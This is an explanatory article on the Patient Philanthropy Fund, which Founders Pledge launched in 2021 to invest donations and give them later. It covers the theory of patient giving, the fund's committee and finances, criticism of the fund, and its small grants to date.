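# The Launch of the Patient Philanthropy Fund by Founders Pledge in 2021

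## What was launched in October 2021, and who was behind it?

The Patient Philanthropy Fund is a charitable fund that invests donations and holds them until its managers judge that a grant would do an unusual amount of good for humanity's long-term future. That may take years, decades or centuries. Founders Pledge, a London charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, opened the fund on 27 October 2021 with $1 million from a group of early donors. The fund's founders expected it to make only a small grant in most years, to keep in practice.

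### Founders Pledge

Members of Founders Pledge commit a share of their present or future wealth to charity, and choose how large that share is. Many pledge part of what they make when they sell their company, so they may pledge years before they have the money. In the meantime, the charity introduces members to one another, researches where donations do the most good, and advises them. When the money arrives, it handles the giving through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a charity. A donor pays money into the account, usually getting tax relief at that point, and recommends grants from it later. Founders Pledge charges no membership fee and takes no cut of the pledges. It relies on donations towards its running costs, such as the $1.5 million grant of December 2020 described in Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)*.

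Open Philanthropy was then among the largest funders of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for how to do the most good. Founders Pledge is part of the movement, as were nearly all the people involved in the fund.

In 2021 the charity's legal name was Founders For Good Ltd. Its *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for that year lists 101 new members, $2.94 billion in new pledges and $61.7 million in grants to end-user charities. The gap between pledges and grants is normal for an organisation whose members hold most of their wealth in unsold shares, and its accounts record only the money it receives. The new fund's first $1 million was less than a fiftieth of what the charity and its members granted that year.

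Founders Pledge members who would rather not pick charities themselves can pay into one of its pooled funds and leave the choice to its researchers. Founders Pledge set up two of these funds in 2020, one for global health and development and one for climate change. The Patient Philanthropy Fund was the third, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Founders Pledge's *Our Funds* says that a pooled fund often grants out donors' money within the year, but makes an exception for the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which it describes as an investment account.

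### Three ideas behind the fund

Investing to give, which people in effective altruism also call patient philanthropy, means investing money now in order to donate it later, when it may do more good. Benjamin Franklin is the standard early example. A French mathematician, Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, had written a parody in which a Franklin-like figure favoured leaving money to grow for centuries and then spending it on utopian projects. Franklin liked the idea and acted on it, leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia on terms that ran for 200 years. By 1990 Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million. Unlike Franklin, the Patient Philanthropy Fund has not fixed a date in advance, so its managers must keep watching for the right time to spend the money.

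The second idea, longtermism, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The argument starts from a premise few people reject, that a person's life matters just as much if it takes place later. It adds that if humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber everyone alive today. On its page for the fund, *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, Founders Pledge speaks of trillions or quadrillions. Someone who accepts both claims has a strong reason to care about anything that could cut humanity's future short or make it permanently bad.

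An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Longtermists think the world spends far too little on reducing such risks. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that people spend more on ice cream each year. Founders Pledge used the same comparison for the launch.

### From a call for input to a launch

Sjir Hoeijmakers, a researcher at Founders Pledge, first proposed the fund on the EA Forum in January 2020 under the working title "Legacy Fund", and asked readers for criticism and for contacts in trust law. The research report, *Investing to Give* (Hoeijmakers, 2020), followed on 30 October 2020 and summarised the case for waiting. The launch post, *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* (Hoeijmakers, 2021), is dated 27 October 2021. The trustees' report for 2021 gives the launch month as November, but this is a mistake,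 since a note to the same accounts gives October, as does the matching note in Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024).

Two texts announced the fund, each for a different audience. Hoeijmakers wrote a few paragraphs for people who already knew the vocabulary. He described a "grantmaking vehicle" that invests money to give away later, with the aim of safeguarding and improving the long-term future. He said that, for the time being, it was a special trust (money held for a narrower purpose) inside the UK charity.

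The other text, Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, addressed entrepreneurs who might never have heard of longtermism, and it doesn't use the word. It opens with "Future people matter" and argues that philanthropists can do a great deal of good by looking far ahead, because markets and governments have little incentive to do so. Founders Pledge considers it vital to support today's best organisations, but it also argues that somebody should have money ready because new threats and opportunities can appear quickly. It therefore called the fund "the ultimate rainy day fund for humanity".

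Founders Pledge cited the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, as a historical model and credited the meetings with crucial contributions to arms control agreements. The conferences illustrate good timing well, because a modest sum paid for conversations that governments were not having, while those conversations could still shape policy. They are a weaker argument for saving money to give later. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference, in 1957, out of his own fortune, and nobody had set the money aside decades earlier for such an occasion. Pugwash needed an attentive rich donor, and the example doesn't show whether a fund with a standing committee would notice such opportunities more reliably than the next Cyrus Eaton.

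### What the launch texts had to say about AI

Founders Pledge mentioned AI only once in its article, in the phrase "from nuclear war to out-of-control AI", which describes a range of threats that could end humanity or reverse its progress. Further down, the charity listed catastrophic climate change, a war between great powers, and a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. It did not explain how AI might get out of control, or give a date or probability. Hoeijmakers named no particular threat in his post.

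Founders Pledge put every donation into one shared pool and earmarked none of the money for AI. The managers could spend it on whichever threat or opportunity seemed to warrant it at the time. A reader of the January 2020 proposal had suggested letting donors label their gifts with a worldview, which the managers would informally take into account. The launch texts don't include this option.

Founders Pledge was already funding AI safety through its ordinary routes, so it would be a mistake to read too much into this silence. The Founders for Good accounts for 2021 include £1.43 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley, and £967,000 for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Together, these grants were roughly three times the new fund's starting capital. Members who wanted to fund AI safety work in 2021 could do so immediately, while the new fund was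 for donors who thought better opportunities, in AI or another field, might come later.

### The committee

The Management Committee, which runs the fund and decides on its grants, began with four members. Philip Trammell was a research associate in economics at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that studied how to do the most good with limited resources. His theoretical work on the timing of philanthropy prompted Founders Pledge to look into the subject. Hoeijmakers, then a senior researcher at Founders Pledge, led the research and the effort to set up the fund, and had earlier co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands.

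Luke Ding brought the financial experience, having held senior positions at the hedge fund Brevan Howard and the bank Merrill Lynch before turning to philanthropy. In 2021 he sat on the board of Founders Pledge and advised the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the movement. Max Daniel chaired the infrastructure fund and was chief of staff at the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which supported academic work on longtermist questions.

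The committee's four members were well qualified for an unusual job, since only a handful of researchers anywhere had worked seriously on when to give by 2021. They also had close ties to one another and to the idea. Two belonged to Founders Pledge, two had roles at the infrastructure fund, and two had produced the research that argued for waiting. Ding sat on both the board that handed over the running of the fund and the committee that received it. None of this suggests impropriety, but such a committee can err by spending too early or by never spending, and its first members had all come to the job through arguments for patience.

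### The first donors, and how others could give

Founders Pledge described the first $1 million as "pre-seed funding", the start-up world's term for the money that gets a company going before its first proper investment round. It named five of the "Founding Partners and Supporters" who had supplied it:

- Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype
- Ignaz Forstmeier, co-founder of Personio, a German maker of personnel software
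- Jacintha Baas, co-founder of Sustainer Homes, a Dutch builder of timber houses
- Austin Che, founder of Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company
- Daniel Yu, founder of Sokowatch, which supplied small shops in East Africa

There were other donors, many of them from the effective altruism community, and the launch texts do not break the total down by donor. Tallinn is the best known of the five in this field. He had funded research on existential risk, including risk from AI, for about a decade, and Founders Pledge's *who we are* lists him among the charity's advisers. The other four were typical of the charity's members, in that they had built companies and were used to investing money long before it paid off.

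Members could contribute from their donor-advised funds. Everyone else could give through EA Funds, a donation platform run from within the movement, with tax relief in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. British taxpayers could also use Gift Aid, which lets the charity reclaim tax on a donation, increasing its value by up to 25%. Non-members now give through the websites every.org and Giving What We Can. Donors cannot take back a gift or move it to another fund, and the investment returns stay in the Patient Philanthropy Fund.

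Hoeijmakers invited questions in his launch post. One reader asked how Founders Pledge had set its targets and whether the public would be able to see the balance. He answered that early conversations had suggested the first $1 million was achievable, that it was large enough for a later donor to feel comfortable adding $100,000 or more, and that it was a nice round number. He promised regular updates to donors and liked the idea of a live counter. The fund's page now displays the sum invested. Another reader wanted tax relief in more countries, so that giving to the fund would never cost a donor more than giving elsewhere. Hoeijmakers agreed in principle but said that Founders Pledge could not make this a priority, because it expected such donations to be small compared with those of its members. He hoped that local effective altruism groups would take it on.

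In the replies to the January 2020 proposal, one reader distinguished two kinds of opportunity that a patient fund might wait for: those found through long, careful evaluation, and those that appear suddenly and need money within days or weeks, as in a global catastrophe. He thought the case for a fund was probably stronger for emergencies. Hoeijmakers replied that the fund would try to serve both. Another reader worried that donors would hesitate to trust a fund that had made no grants for thirty years, and suggested making small grants along the way to prove its competence, an idea that became part of the plan.

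### A sceptical reception

The launch drew more criticism outside the movement. Three weeks later Rojc (2021), in *A New Fund Wants to Embrace "Patient Philanthropy"*, an article for the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, called it "jarring" to hear of a project devoted to spending less during a pandemic. His main complaint was that the fund was unnecessary, because foundations and donor-advised funds already keep enormous sums invested. Even if the fund reached the $100 million that Founders Pledge hoped for and then grew for decades, it would be small compared with the wealth of the richest billionaires, and smaller still compared with a government budget. In his view, what is missing in a disaster is the will to release money that already exists.

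If will is what is scarce, that is also an argument for the fund, because its owners have already agreed to spend it on humanity's survival, unlike those of an ordinary endowment. Trammell had told Vox, in remarks that Rojc quotes, that the fund would do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in other funding, and in the second case the billionaires would not have stepped in. The complaint about size is harder to answer. With $1 million, or even several, the fund could rescue a small organisation or pay for another Pugwash, but it could not pay for the response to a catastrophe.

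Rojc also thought the fund should pick one existential threat and prepare for it by building knowledge and supporting the careers of researchers who might later manage the money. He acknowledged that this would narrow the fund's options. Founders Pledge had taken the opposite approach, assuming it could not know in 2021 which threat would matter most when the time came to spend.

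## Why did Founders Pledge expect money to do more good later?

In its January 2020 proposal, Founders Pledge (2020) gave three reasons investing might do more good than giving immediately. Most people want things sooner rather than later, so a patient donor can buy influence over the future cheaply. Investors demand higher returns for taking risks, and a donor with very long-term aims may mind those risks less. Waiting also gives researchers time to learn which gifts do the most good.

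Founders Pledge also gave three reasons for doubt. The present may be one of the most influential times in history, in which case money would matter most now. A catastrophe or a change in the law could destroy the fund or take it away. And people who would misuse the fund could gain control of it, or its managers could fail to keep up with new moral and factual insights. Founders Pledge was very unsure about all six points, but it still thought there was a more than 50% chance that a well-governed fund, if legally possible, would be among the best longtermist giving opportunities it knew of.

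### The price of impatience

The essay *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* explains why other people's impatience might help a donor who waits. RPTP stands for "rates of pure time preference", where pure time preference means wanting something sooner merely because it is sooner. Part of the return on an investment reflects people's expectation that they will be richer later, when an extra pound will matter less to them. A donor gains nothing from that part by waiting, because the people they hope to help will probably be richer too. The rest of the return rewards people for putting off what they would rather have now, so a donor who doesn't share their impatience gains from it by waiting. If this part is one percentage point a year, a gift made in a century does about 2.7 times as much good as one made now.

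Philip Trammell, the Oxford economist on the fund's committee, turned this idea into a theory of when to spend. The simplest case has a single funder who draws on one pot of money for ever. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, gives the best yearly spending rate in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, crediting the formula to Trammell and the result behind it to the economist Frank Ramsey:

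best yearly spending rate = (rη − r + δ) / η

Here r is the yearly return on the invested money, and δ (delta) is the rate at which the funder discounts future good, whether out of impatience or because the future might not arrive. The letter η (eta) measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as spending rises. When η is 1, doubling a year's spending halves the good that the next pound does.

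When η is 1, the formula reduces to δ. With invented numbers, a patient funder with a δ of 0.5% should spend 0.5% of its money each year, and an impatient one with a δ of 4% should spend 4%. If η is 2 and investments return 5%, the two rates are closer together, at 2.75% and 4.5%. So patience is a reason for a lone funder to spend more slowly, but not to spend nothing for decades.

That more extreme conclusion depends on other funders, which *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) added to the problem. Suppose that a patient and an impatient funder support the same cause, each with $100 million and the discount rates above, and that η is 1. The patient funder would like the combined $200 million to pay out 0.5% a year, or $1 million, but the impatient one is already spending $4 million. By the patient funder's standards, this is too much now and will leave too little for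 later, so it does best to spend nothing and let its investments grow. If both earn 5% and the impatient funder doesn't react to the patient one, the patient funder waits about fifty years, until its pot is seven times the size of the other. A patient funder who starts with only $1 million has to wait about 160 years.

Trammell has suggested waiting about fifty years before spending on a narrow cause with two funders of equal size. For a cause as broad as raising human consumption, he suggested perhaps a thousand years, and he accepted that such a fund would probably not last that long. Waiting could still do the most good on average, because the few funds that survived would be enormous.

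*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models how funders react to one another as a game between patient and impatient players. In the simplest versions, the patient players spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient have an advantage because they can spend freely, knowing that others will fund the later years. But patience is still worthwhile, especially for small funders. As a patient player's share of the total budget shrinks towards zero, the payoff from acting patiently, compared with spending at an impatient rate, typically grows without limit. This favours patience for a fund with $1 million, provided that the money already in its field belongs to less patient funders.

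One reader of Founders Pledge's proposal doubted that investors earn much by waiting. The real risk-free rate, which is what a very safe investment earns above inflation, is usually between −1% and 2% a year. This objection is somewhat weaker when η is 1, because the return then drops out of the formula, and a lone patient funder should spread spending over many years even if the money barely grows. Still, low returns make waiting much less rewarding, and nobody could reach a 160-fold or 700-fold advantage with government bonds.

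The same reader thought the argument from risk was a mistake. An investor can borrow at the safe rate, put the loan into shares and collect the difference without having saved anything. That difference, the risk premium, is therefore payment for bearing risk, not for patience. This seems right in theory. Dickens later took a similar view in *Should patient philanthropists invest differently?* (2022), concluding that patient donors should favour risky and hard-to-sell investments slightly more than others do, but by too little to matter in practice. The argument from risk still has some practical force, because a charity with no assets of its own can hardly run a portfolio of borrowed money, so it stops earning the premium once it has given its money away.

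### Mary's million dollars

In *Investing to Give*, the October 2020 report, Hoeijmakers treated time preference as a separate, theoretical argument and built a model on other grounds. Its subject is Mary, a fictional Founders Pledge member with $1 million who cares about people regardless of where or when they live. She can give the money today to the best opportunity that Founders Pledge can find, or put it in a share index fund for ten years and give it then. The model compares the two with an impact ratio, the good done by waiting divided by the good done by giving now:

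impact ratio = financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

Financial returns are how much the money grows. Persistence is how much of the money still goes to high-impact causes after ten years, allowing for theft, legal trouble and value drift (the risk that later managers pursue aims the donors did not share). The last factor compares how much good a dollar does at the best opportunity Founders Pledge can find ten years from now with how much it does at the best one today.

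As an invented example, suppose that Mary's money doubles and persistence is 0.8. If the best opportunities are as good as before, the ratio is 1.6. If researchers have meanwhile found something ten times better, it is 16. If other donors have already funded the best projects and the rest are only 0.3 times as good, it is 0.48, and she should have given at once. Hoeijmakers used a range of values for each factor, mostly from historical data and expert surveys, and warned readers to take the precise results "with a pinch of salt".

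In the model, Mary has a 70% chance of doing more good by waiting than by giving now, and on average she does nine times as much. The ratio has a 90% probability of being between 0.1 and nearly 40.

The ratio can average about nine despite a 30% chance of doing worse, because a small chance of a very large ratio raises the average. In a second invented example, the ratio has a 30% chance of being 0.3, a 50% chance of being 2 and a 20% chance of being 40. The average is 0.09 + 1 + 8, or about 9.1, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the least likely outcome. Compared with what she could have done today, Mary would most likely do either about twice as much good or somewhat less good, with a small chance of doing vastly more.

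The published interval gives much the same result. A lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with 90% of its weight between 0.1 and 40 has a median of 2 and an average of about 10. A ratio of 2 is roughly what Mary gets if her money doubles and nothing else changes. Hoeijmakers found that financial returns explained why waiting usually does more good, while the change in cost-effectiveness explained why the average was so high. But the doubling was nominal, and at 2% inflation a doubled sum buys only about 1.6 times as much.

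The high average therefore rests on the expert survey. Most of the experts thought that exogenous learning, which happens whether or not Mary gives now, would improve giving opportunities over the decade more than anything else would, and would outweigh the effect of more donors competing for the best projects. Many saw a meaningful chance that it would make the best opportunities more than ten times as cost-effective. The argument for such large gains is that research on helping the long-term future had barely begun. But the experts did not all agree, and Hoeijmakers acknowledged important limits in the survey's method and sample. He also thought it somewhat plausible that the best opportunities would get worse.

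A model like this is sensitive to extreme high values, and repeated runs of an early version, from July 2020, gave ten-year averages from 13 to 13,000. Part of the difficulty is that the factors are not independent. If investments do very well, other donors with the same aims also become richer, and the best projects fill up faster. In the final report, Hoeijmakers judged such correlations, and the effects of the investments themselves, too weak to change the overall balance. Rojc, the fund's critic at Inside Philanthropy, saw another danger in the investments, which was that money put wherever it earns most may do harm before it is given away.

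Hoeijmakers also ran the comparison for donors with two other aims, drawing on groups that evaluate charities in those fields.

| Donor's aim | Average impact ratio | Chance that waiting wins |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the long-term future | 9 | 70% |
| Helping people alive now | 2.1 | 50% |
| Reducing animal suffering in the near term | 4.2 | 60% |

The figures for people alive now are lower, probably because development economists and charity evaluators have studied that field for much longer, which leaves fewer discoveries to wait for. For animals, he expected many gifts made now to attract more money and people, which weakens the case for waiting.

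Despite the figure of nine, he did not think he could confidently claim that investing to give beats giving today. He called it "very promising" for individual longtermist donors and recommended that members at least consider it for part of their giving. His advice is weaker for budgets above $100 million, because a donor that large changes how much money a whole field gives and saves, and faces diminishing returns in any one year. The fund's ten-year target was $100 million, at the edge of the range for which the research was written. Founders Pledge has since noted on its *Investing to give report* (2020) that some details may be out of date, though its overall views have not changed.

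### Franklin's bequests and the choice of date

Mary's ten-year limit is arbitrary, and so was Benjamin Franklin's limit of two hundred years. According to a review by the philosopher Joseph Heath, which a reader quoted in reply to Founders Pledge's proposal, Franklin wanted only a quarter of the money to stay invested after the first hundred years. The sums that the two cities held in 1990 had grown from that quarter. Franklin also wanted the cities to lend the money to married men under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship and could find two people to co-sign the loan, rather than simply seek the highest return.

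The gap between the cities illustrates how sensitive such plans are to growth rates. Over two centuries, a difference of 0.4 percentage points a year is enough to leave one fund with more than twice as much as another that began with the same sum. Growth alone isn't enough to judge whether Franklin chose well. One reader of Hoeijmakers's report asked what the money had eventually paid for, and whether it would have done more good if spent on the best causes of Franklin's day. Answering that would require comparing both uses, and the 1990 balance helps assess only one of them.

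Franklin also had a humorous imitator in the 2492 Club, which Cliff Landesman described in 1995. About a dozen small donors had each put less than $25 into a mutual fund account, which is due to pay out to the anti-hunger charity Oxfam America in 2492, a thousand years after Columbus reached the Americas. The members hoped it would grow to more than $26 million in 1992 dollars, and Landesman called them gamblers.

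A fund that can choose when to give has an advantage over both. Giving is irreversible, but a donor who invests can still give next year. Hoeijmakers based a strategy on this, which he called "watch then pounce", in which a fund keeps its money invested and looks out for a rare, exceptional chance to use it. This can work even if giving opportunities get worse on average, since the fund needs only a few very good ones. It also works with a fairly small fund, because a limited sum provides most of the benefit.

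In Vox's *A charity that won’t pay out for centuries?* (2021), Trammell told Sigal Samuel that the MacArthur Foundation's recent withdrawal from nuclear security had roughly halved philanthropic funding for the field. MacArthur had been the largest foundation funding that work. A patient fund could step in after such a loss, and Trammell wanted it to be ready in case the main funders of AI safety or pandemic protection also withdrew. The organisations, staff and need would already be there, so the fund would only have to replace the money.

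Waiting to spend until an emergency works less well when a problem calls for years of preparation. Another reader of the January 2020 proposal pointed to climate change, which early and heavy spending could have dealt with most cheaply, and to Taiwan's response to COVID-19, which showed the value of being ready. Epidemiologists can't be trained quickly once a crisis begins, so a fund that spends only in emergencies relies on others to have paid for such capacity beforehand.

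A fund can also wait too long. If the impact ratio is above 1 every time the managers calculate it, they will never give anything. Hoeijmakers thought the waiting could end if learning slowed down permanently, expected returns fell substantially, or an extraordinary opportunity appeared. Managers would have to judge whether any of these had happened, and they couldn't use the ten-year model to calculate a date for giving.

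The fund must also survive for centuries. Persistence mattered least of the three factors in Mary's case, but her case covers only ten years. Sceptics point to the many charities that set out to last and failed, among them Islamic endowments known as waqfs. Trammell replies that some of these charities may never have aimed at permanence, a point that gave the forum discussion *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* its title. Another point in that discussion is that, even after a great many failures, a new fund could still have a small but worthwhile chance of lasting a thousand years. Both points are fair, but they support a much smaller chance than the 70% that Mary has.

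### What only giving now can achieve

The model leaves out what Hoeijmakers calls investment-like giving, meaning donations that mainly create more money or people for good causes later. His plainest example is persuading a like-minded person to invest to give when they would otherwise have given nothing. If $1,000 of outreach brings in $3,000 of new commitments, that is a higher return than a decade in the stock market, and the new donors benefit from later research just as Mary would. Hoeijmakers accepted that such gifts could match or exceed investment returns even over long periods.

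This is probably the most serious gap in the argument, and several sympathetic readers thought so too. One who leaned towards investing said it was the main reason he might be wrong. Another leaned towards giving now, because many talented people had never thought about which problems matter most and would do far more good if offered a job working on one. But the growth stops if these recruits spend everything within a year, and the gain is smaller than it looks if they would have done something useful anyway. Founders Pledge had no general estimate of the return on such gifts to compare with the return on shares.

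Another reader objected that almost every good gift grows in this way, since a child who escapes malaria or poverty goes on to help others. Hoeijmakers answered that the analysis already included most of these effects. Investment-like giving covers only gifts whose gains go back into the best opportunities available later. The reader was not persuaded that the long-run effects of improving a life could be measured well enough to compare them with the returns on an investment account.

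A similar problem is that if every donor waits, nobody learns how to do the work better. The sceptical reader who had questioned the risk premium also pointed out that DVD players became cheap because people bought the expensive early ones, which gave manufacturers experience and suppliers a reason to adapt. Charities that distribute mosquito nets and deworming pills improved in the same way. A donor who had waited could have bought more nets for the same money, but only because others had paid the higher price.

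The full report addresses part of this. In a passage that a commenter quoted, Founders Pledge distinguishes exogenous learning, which happens without Mary, from endogenous learning, which she brings about by paying for research or trying a new kind of project. Endogenous learning is a reason for her to give now. The calculation therefore works for one donor with $1 million, whose absence would hardly slow the field, but it works less well if many donors follow the fund's example. One commenter asked why a donor who expects valuable insights shouldn't pay to get them sooner, and Hoeijmakers agreed that there was a strong case for funding research on priorities now. Money can't speed up some learning, though, because some experiments take years and some studies have to wait for the results of others.

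### People in need today

The moral objection to waiting is older than the fund. The philosopher Dan Moller published a paper titled "Should we let people starve – for now?" in 2006. Samuel brought the objection to a wider public in a Vox article in November 2021. She wrote that billions of people, and many more animals, are suffering now, and that many of us feel some duty to help them. Cheap and effective remedies already exist for some of their problems. She added that giving now can make generosity a habit.

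Trammell said that poverty was absolutely worth donating towards today, but that so few people give patiently that some money should move that way. He thought philanthropists tend to spend too fast, partly because it makes them look good. He hoped that patient giving would become normal, with everyone paying in a little as they would for insurance. This answers the charge that the fund's supporters want to abandon the poor, but it doesn't show that the next $1,000 should go to the fund rather than to mosquito nets. It also gives readers who think urgent suffering has a special claim on us no reason to change their minds.

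Some defenders of waiting argue that it can be better for the poor as well. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares a 5.2% yearly return on shares with income growth of 2.62%. If an extra pound is worth half as much to somebody twice as rich, money invested for ten years does about 28% more good than the same money given now, because it grows faster than the recipients' need for it shrinks. The result depends heavily on that assumption. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, sometimes assumes that the value of extra money falls faster as people grow richer, in which case there is a best date for giving and waiting beyond it does harm. Under either assumption, waiting does little for people who die in the meantime.

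Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, argues that a donor with $10 billion could give it all to poor people through GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash transfers, and the recipients could invest it themselves in a global share fund at 7% a year. If they would rather spend the money, a donor who invests it for a century is overruling them. This is a strong objection to waiting on behalf of people who are alive and able to choose. It is weaker against a fund for the long-term future, because today's recipients decide for themselves and their families, and the people of 2126 have no say either way.

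## How was the fund meant to work, and what has it done?

### A trust inside another charity

The Patient Philanthropy Fund is a special trust with no legal existence of its own. Founders Pledge Ltd, which was called Founders For Good until January 2023, holds the money and is the sole trustee. In June 2022 the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered the fund as a "linked charity". Founders Pledge explained in its accounts for that year that this status means it could later make the fund an independent charity. Until then, Founders Pledge handles the finances and the audit, and the Management Committee decides how to use the money.

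This arrangement protects donors mainly against Founders Pledge itself. As trustee, the charity has to keep to the trust's purpose, so it may not spend the money on salaries or mosquito nets, however short of cash it is. If Founders Pledge went bankrupt, its creditors should have no claim on the fund, provided the books clearly identify the fund's assets.

The trust does much less to guard against value drift. Its purpose, improving the long-term future, is so broad that a later committee could defend almost any grant in good faith. Founders Pledge also appoints the committee, so a future board with different ideas could probably appoint members who shared them. The law could also change, which no trust can prevent.

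The committee has grown from four members to five. Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) lists the new member as Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto who was then also director of the Global Priorities Institute. She co-founded the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, a useful background for a committee that must judge when to act. Her appointment did little to broaden the committee's affiliations, though, since Philip Trammell worked at the same institute.

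By then Sjir Hoeijmakers had become chief executive of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Max Daniel had moved to Open Philanthropy, and Luke Ding was still on the Founders Pledge board. The fund's page listed the same five people in November 2026, although some of the job titles it gave predated those in the 2024 review.

### One index fund, and no fees

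On the advice of its investment committee, Founders Pledge chose the Vanguard FTSE Global All Cap Index Fund, which holds shares in thousands of companies around the world. An index fund buys shares in companies roughly in proportion to their size, so it doesn't need analysts to pick winners and its fees are low. The Patient Philanthropy Fund made its first investment in February 2022. Until then its money was in cash, as were all of Founders Pledge's funds, according to the organization's 2021 accounts.

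Founders Pledge pays the fund's running costs, so all of each gift goes into the investment. In effect, the donors who pay for Founders Pledge's staff and offices also subsidise the fund.

Shares suit a fund that may wait for decades, but they are less suitable for an emergency fund. World share prices fell by about a third within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A much worse pandemic or a war between great powers would probably make them fall further, and the committee would then have to sell when prices were lowest. This is less of a problem if the committee is spending because a major funder has left a field while markets are calm.

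### Four phases

Founders Pledge divided the fund's growth into phases, according to its size.

| Phase | Size of the fund | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | $1 million | Set up the legal structure, the committee and a first grantmaking policy |
| Early development | $1–10 million | Make small grants, add one or two committee members, publish updated research |
| Growth to maturity | $10–100 million | Widen the investments, add research partners, prepare for independence |
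| Spin-out | $100 million | Become an independent charity and hire staff |

Hoeijmakers admitted that these thresholds were somewhat arbitrary, but he gave reasons for them. At about $10 million, a fund can start to invest in private companies. Smaller funds have trouble getting into such deals, and the costs and risks are too great for them. At $100 million, the fund can make every kind of investment and cover its own costs.

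He also expected a $100 million fund to be more than the Founders Pledge board would want to be responsible for, and too large a part of the charity's work to belong inside it. This reason has weakened as the Founders Pledge group has grown. At the end of 2021 the whole group had £26 million, about a third of such a fund. By the end of 2024, according to Founders Pledge, it had £129 million.

Hoeijmakers wanted a clear commitment to independence, so the fund was to leave Founders Pledge after ten years even if it had not reached $100 million, as long as it had at least $10 million. Founders Pledge repeated that minimum in its 2024 review but doesn't mention it on the fund's current page, where it promises a spin-out "after 10 years or when the balance reaches $100m". It may have dropped the condition or just shortened the sentence.

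Without the $10 million minimum, the fund could have to become independent before it can support itself. It is likely to be well short of that amount when the ten years end in October 2031. If it earns 7% a year and receives no more gifts, it will have about $4.5 million by then. One employee costing $100,000 a year would use more than 2% of the fund annually, or nearly a third of its return, and an independent charity would have other expenses.

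### Gifts, gains and the distance to $10 million

On 22 November 2026 the fund's page showed a balance of $3,249,320, or £2,406,904. In its review two years earlier, Founders Pledge reported that the fund had £1.99 million, of which £1.52 million came from donors and £470,000 from investment growth. Founders Pledge described this growth as a 30% increase since the first investment. Donors gave at different times, so 30% isn't the return on any one gift.

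The charity's annual accounts provide a partial check on these figures. They don't list the fund's balance separately, but they show the listed investments (mainly shares and funds traded on markets) that the UK charity owned.

| End of year | UK charity's listed investments | Change during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | |
| 2022 | £1,245,348 | £1,631,926 bought, £390,677 sold, £4,099 gained |
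| 2023 | £1,734,767 | Up £489,419 |
| 2024 | £2,056,805 | £29,716 bought, £292,322 gained |

These investments are very probably the fund. Their 2024 total is close to the £1.99 million in the review, which Founders Pledge published a few weeks before the end of that year. The split between gifts and gains also fits if the group's investment gain of about £210,000 in 2023 came entirely from the UK charity's holdings. In that case, the charity put in £1.55 million net over the three years and gained £506,000.

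In its 2022 accounts, Founders Pledge placed the Patient Philanthropy Fund's investments among its unrestricted assets, which it may use for any of its purposes, although it described the fund as restricted. In the 2024 accounts, the comparison figures for 2023 put the listed investments under restricted funds. The earlier entry was probably a mistake, but a fund meant to last for centuries relies on its trustee to keep accurate records.

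The accounts also suggest that the fund was receiving almost no new money by 2024. If the listed investments are the fund's, Founders Pledge added less than £30,000 to them that year, and about nine-tenths of their growth came from the stock market. Some gifts may have been held in cash and not yet invested. From the end of 2024 to November 2026, the fund's balance rose by another £350,000, or 17%, including both gifts and investment gains. Strong stock market returns alone could explain that increase.

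In late 2024 Founders Pledge still hoped the fund would reach $10 million "within the next couple of years". Two years later it had about a third of that. To reach $10 million by October 2031 without new gifts, it would have to grow by about 26% a year. With a 7% return, it would need about $1 million a year in gifts. Donors gave a little under $2 million in the first three years, and half of that came at the launch.

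A single wealthy donor could close the gap. One person gave $40 million to Founders Pledge's Climate Fund in 2024. Without such a gift, the patient fund would reach $10 million in about 2043 and $100 million in about 2077, assuming a steady 7% return.

Founders Pledge opened its 2024 review by inviting readers to imagine multiplying their giving by 750,000, roughly what 7% a year achieves over two centuries. It took the rate from the American stock market's average return over the past century, after inflation. It also calculated that $2 million would become $16 million by 2054 and $128 million by 2084. The arithmetic is right, but the American market was among the most successful of the century, and an investor in global shares can't count on the same return.

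Giving What We Can, Hoeijmakers's new employer, has also stopped recommending the fund. It explains on its page for the fund that it used to recommend it because Founders Pledge, an evaluator focused on impact, managed it. It now recommends only programmes backed by evaluators that it has investigated and decided to rely on, and this fund does not qualify. Giving What We Can does not assess individual charities itself, so it has not judged the fund, and it still accepts donations for it.

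### Grants of a few thousand dollars

The committee had made no large grant by November 2026. In the 2024 review, Founders Pledge said that no need or opportunity had been exceptional enough to justify one. The committee's small grants are meant to be between 0.1% and 1% of the fund, and so far they have been near the bottom of that range.

| Year | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
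| 2022 | Peace and Security Funders Group | An analysis of funding for nuclear security | $2,000 |
| 2023 | Emerging Challenges Fund, run by Longview Philanthropy | Work on catastrophic and existential risks | $2,000 |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | British policy on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology | $2,600 |
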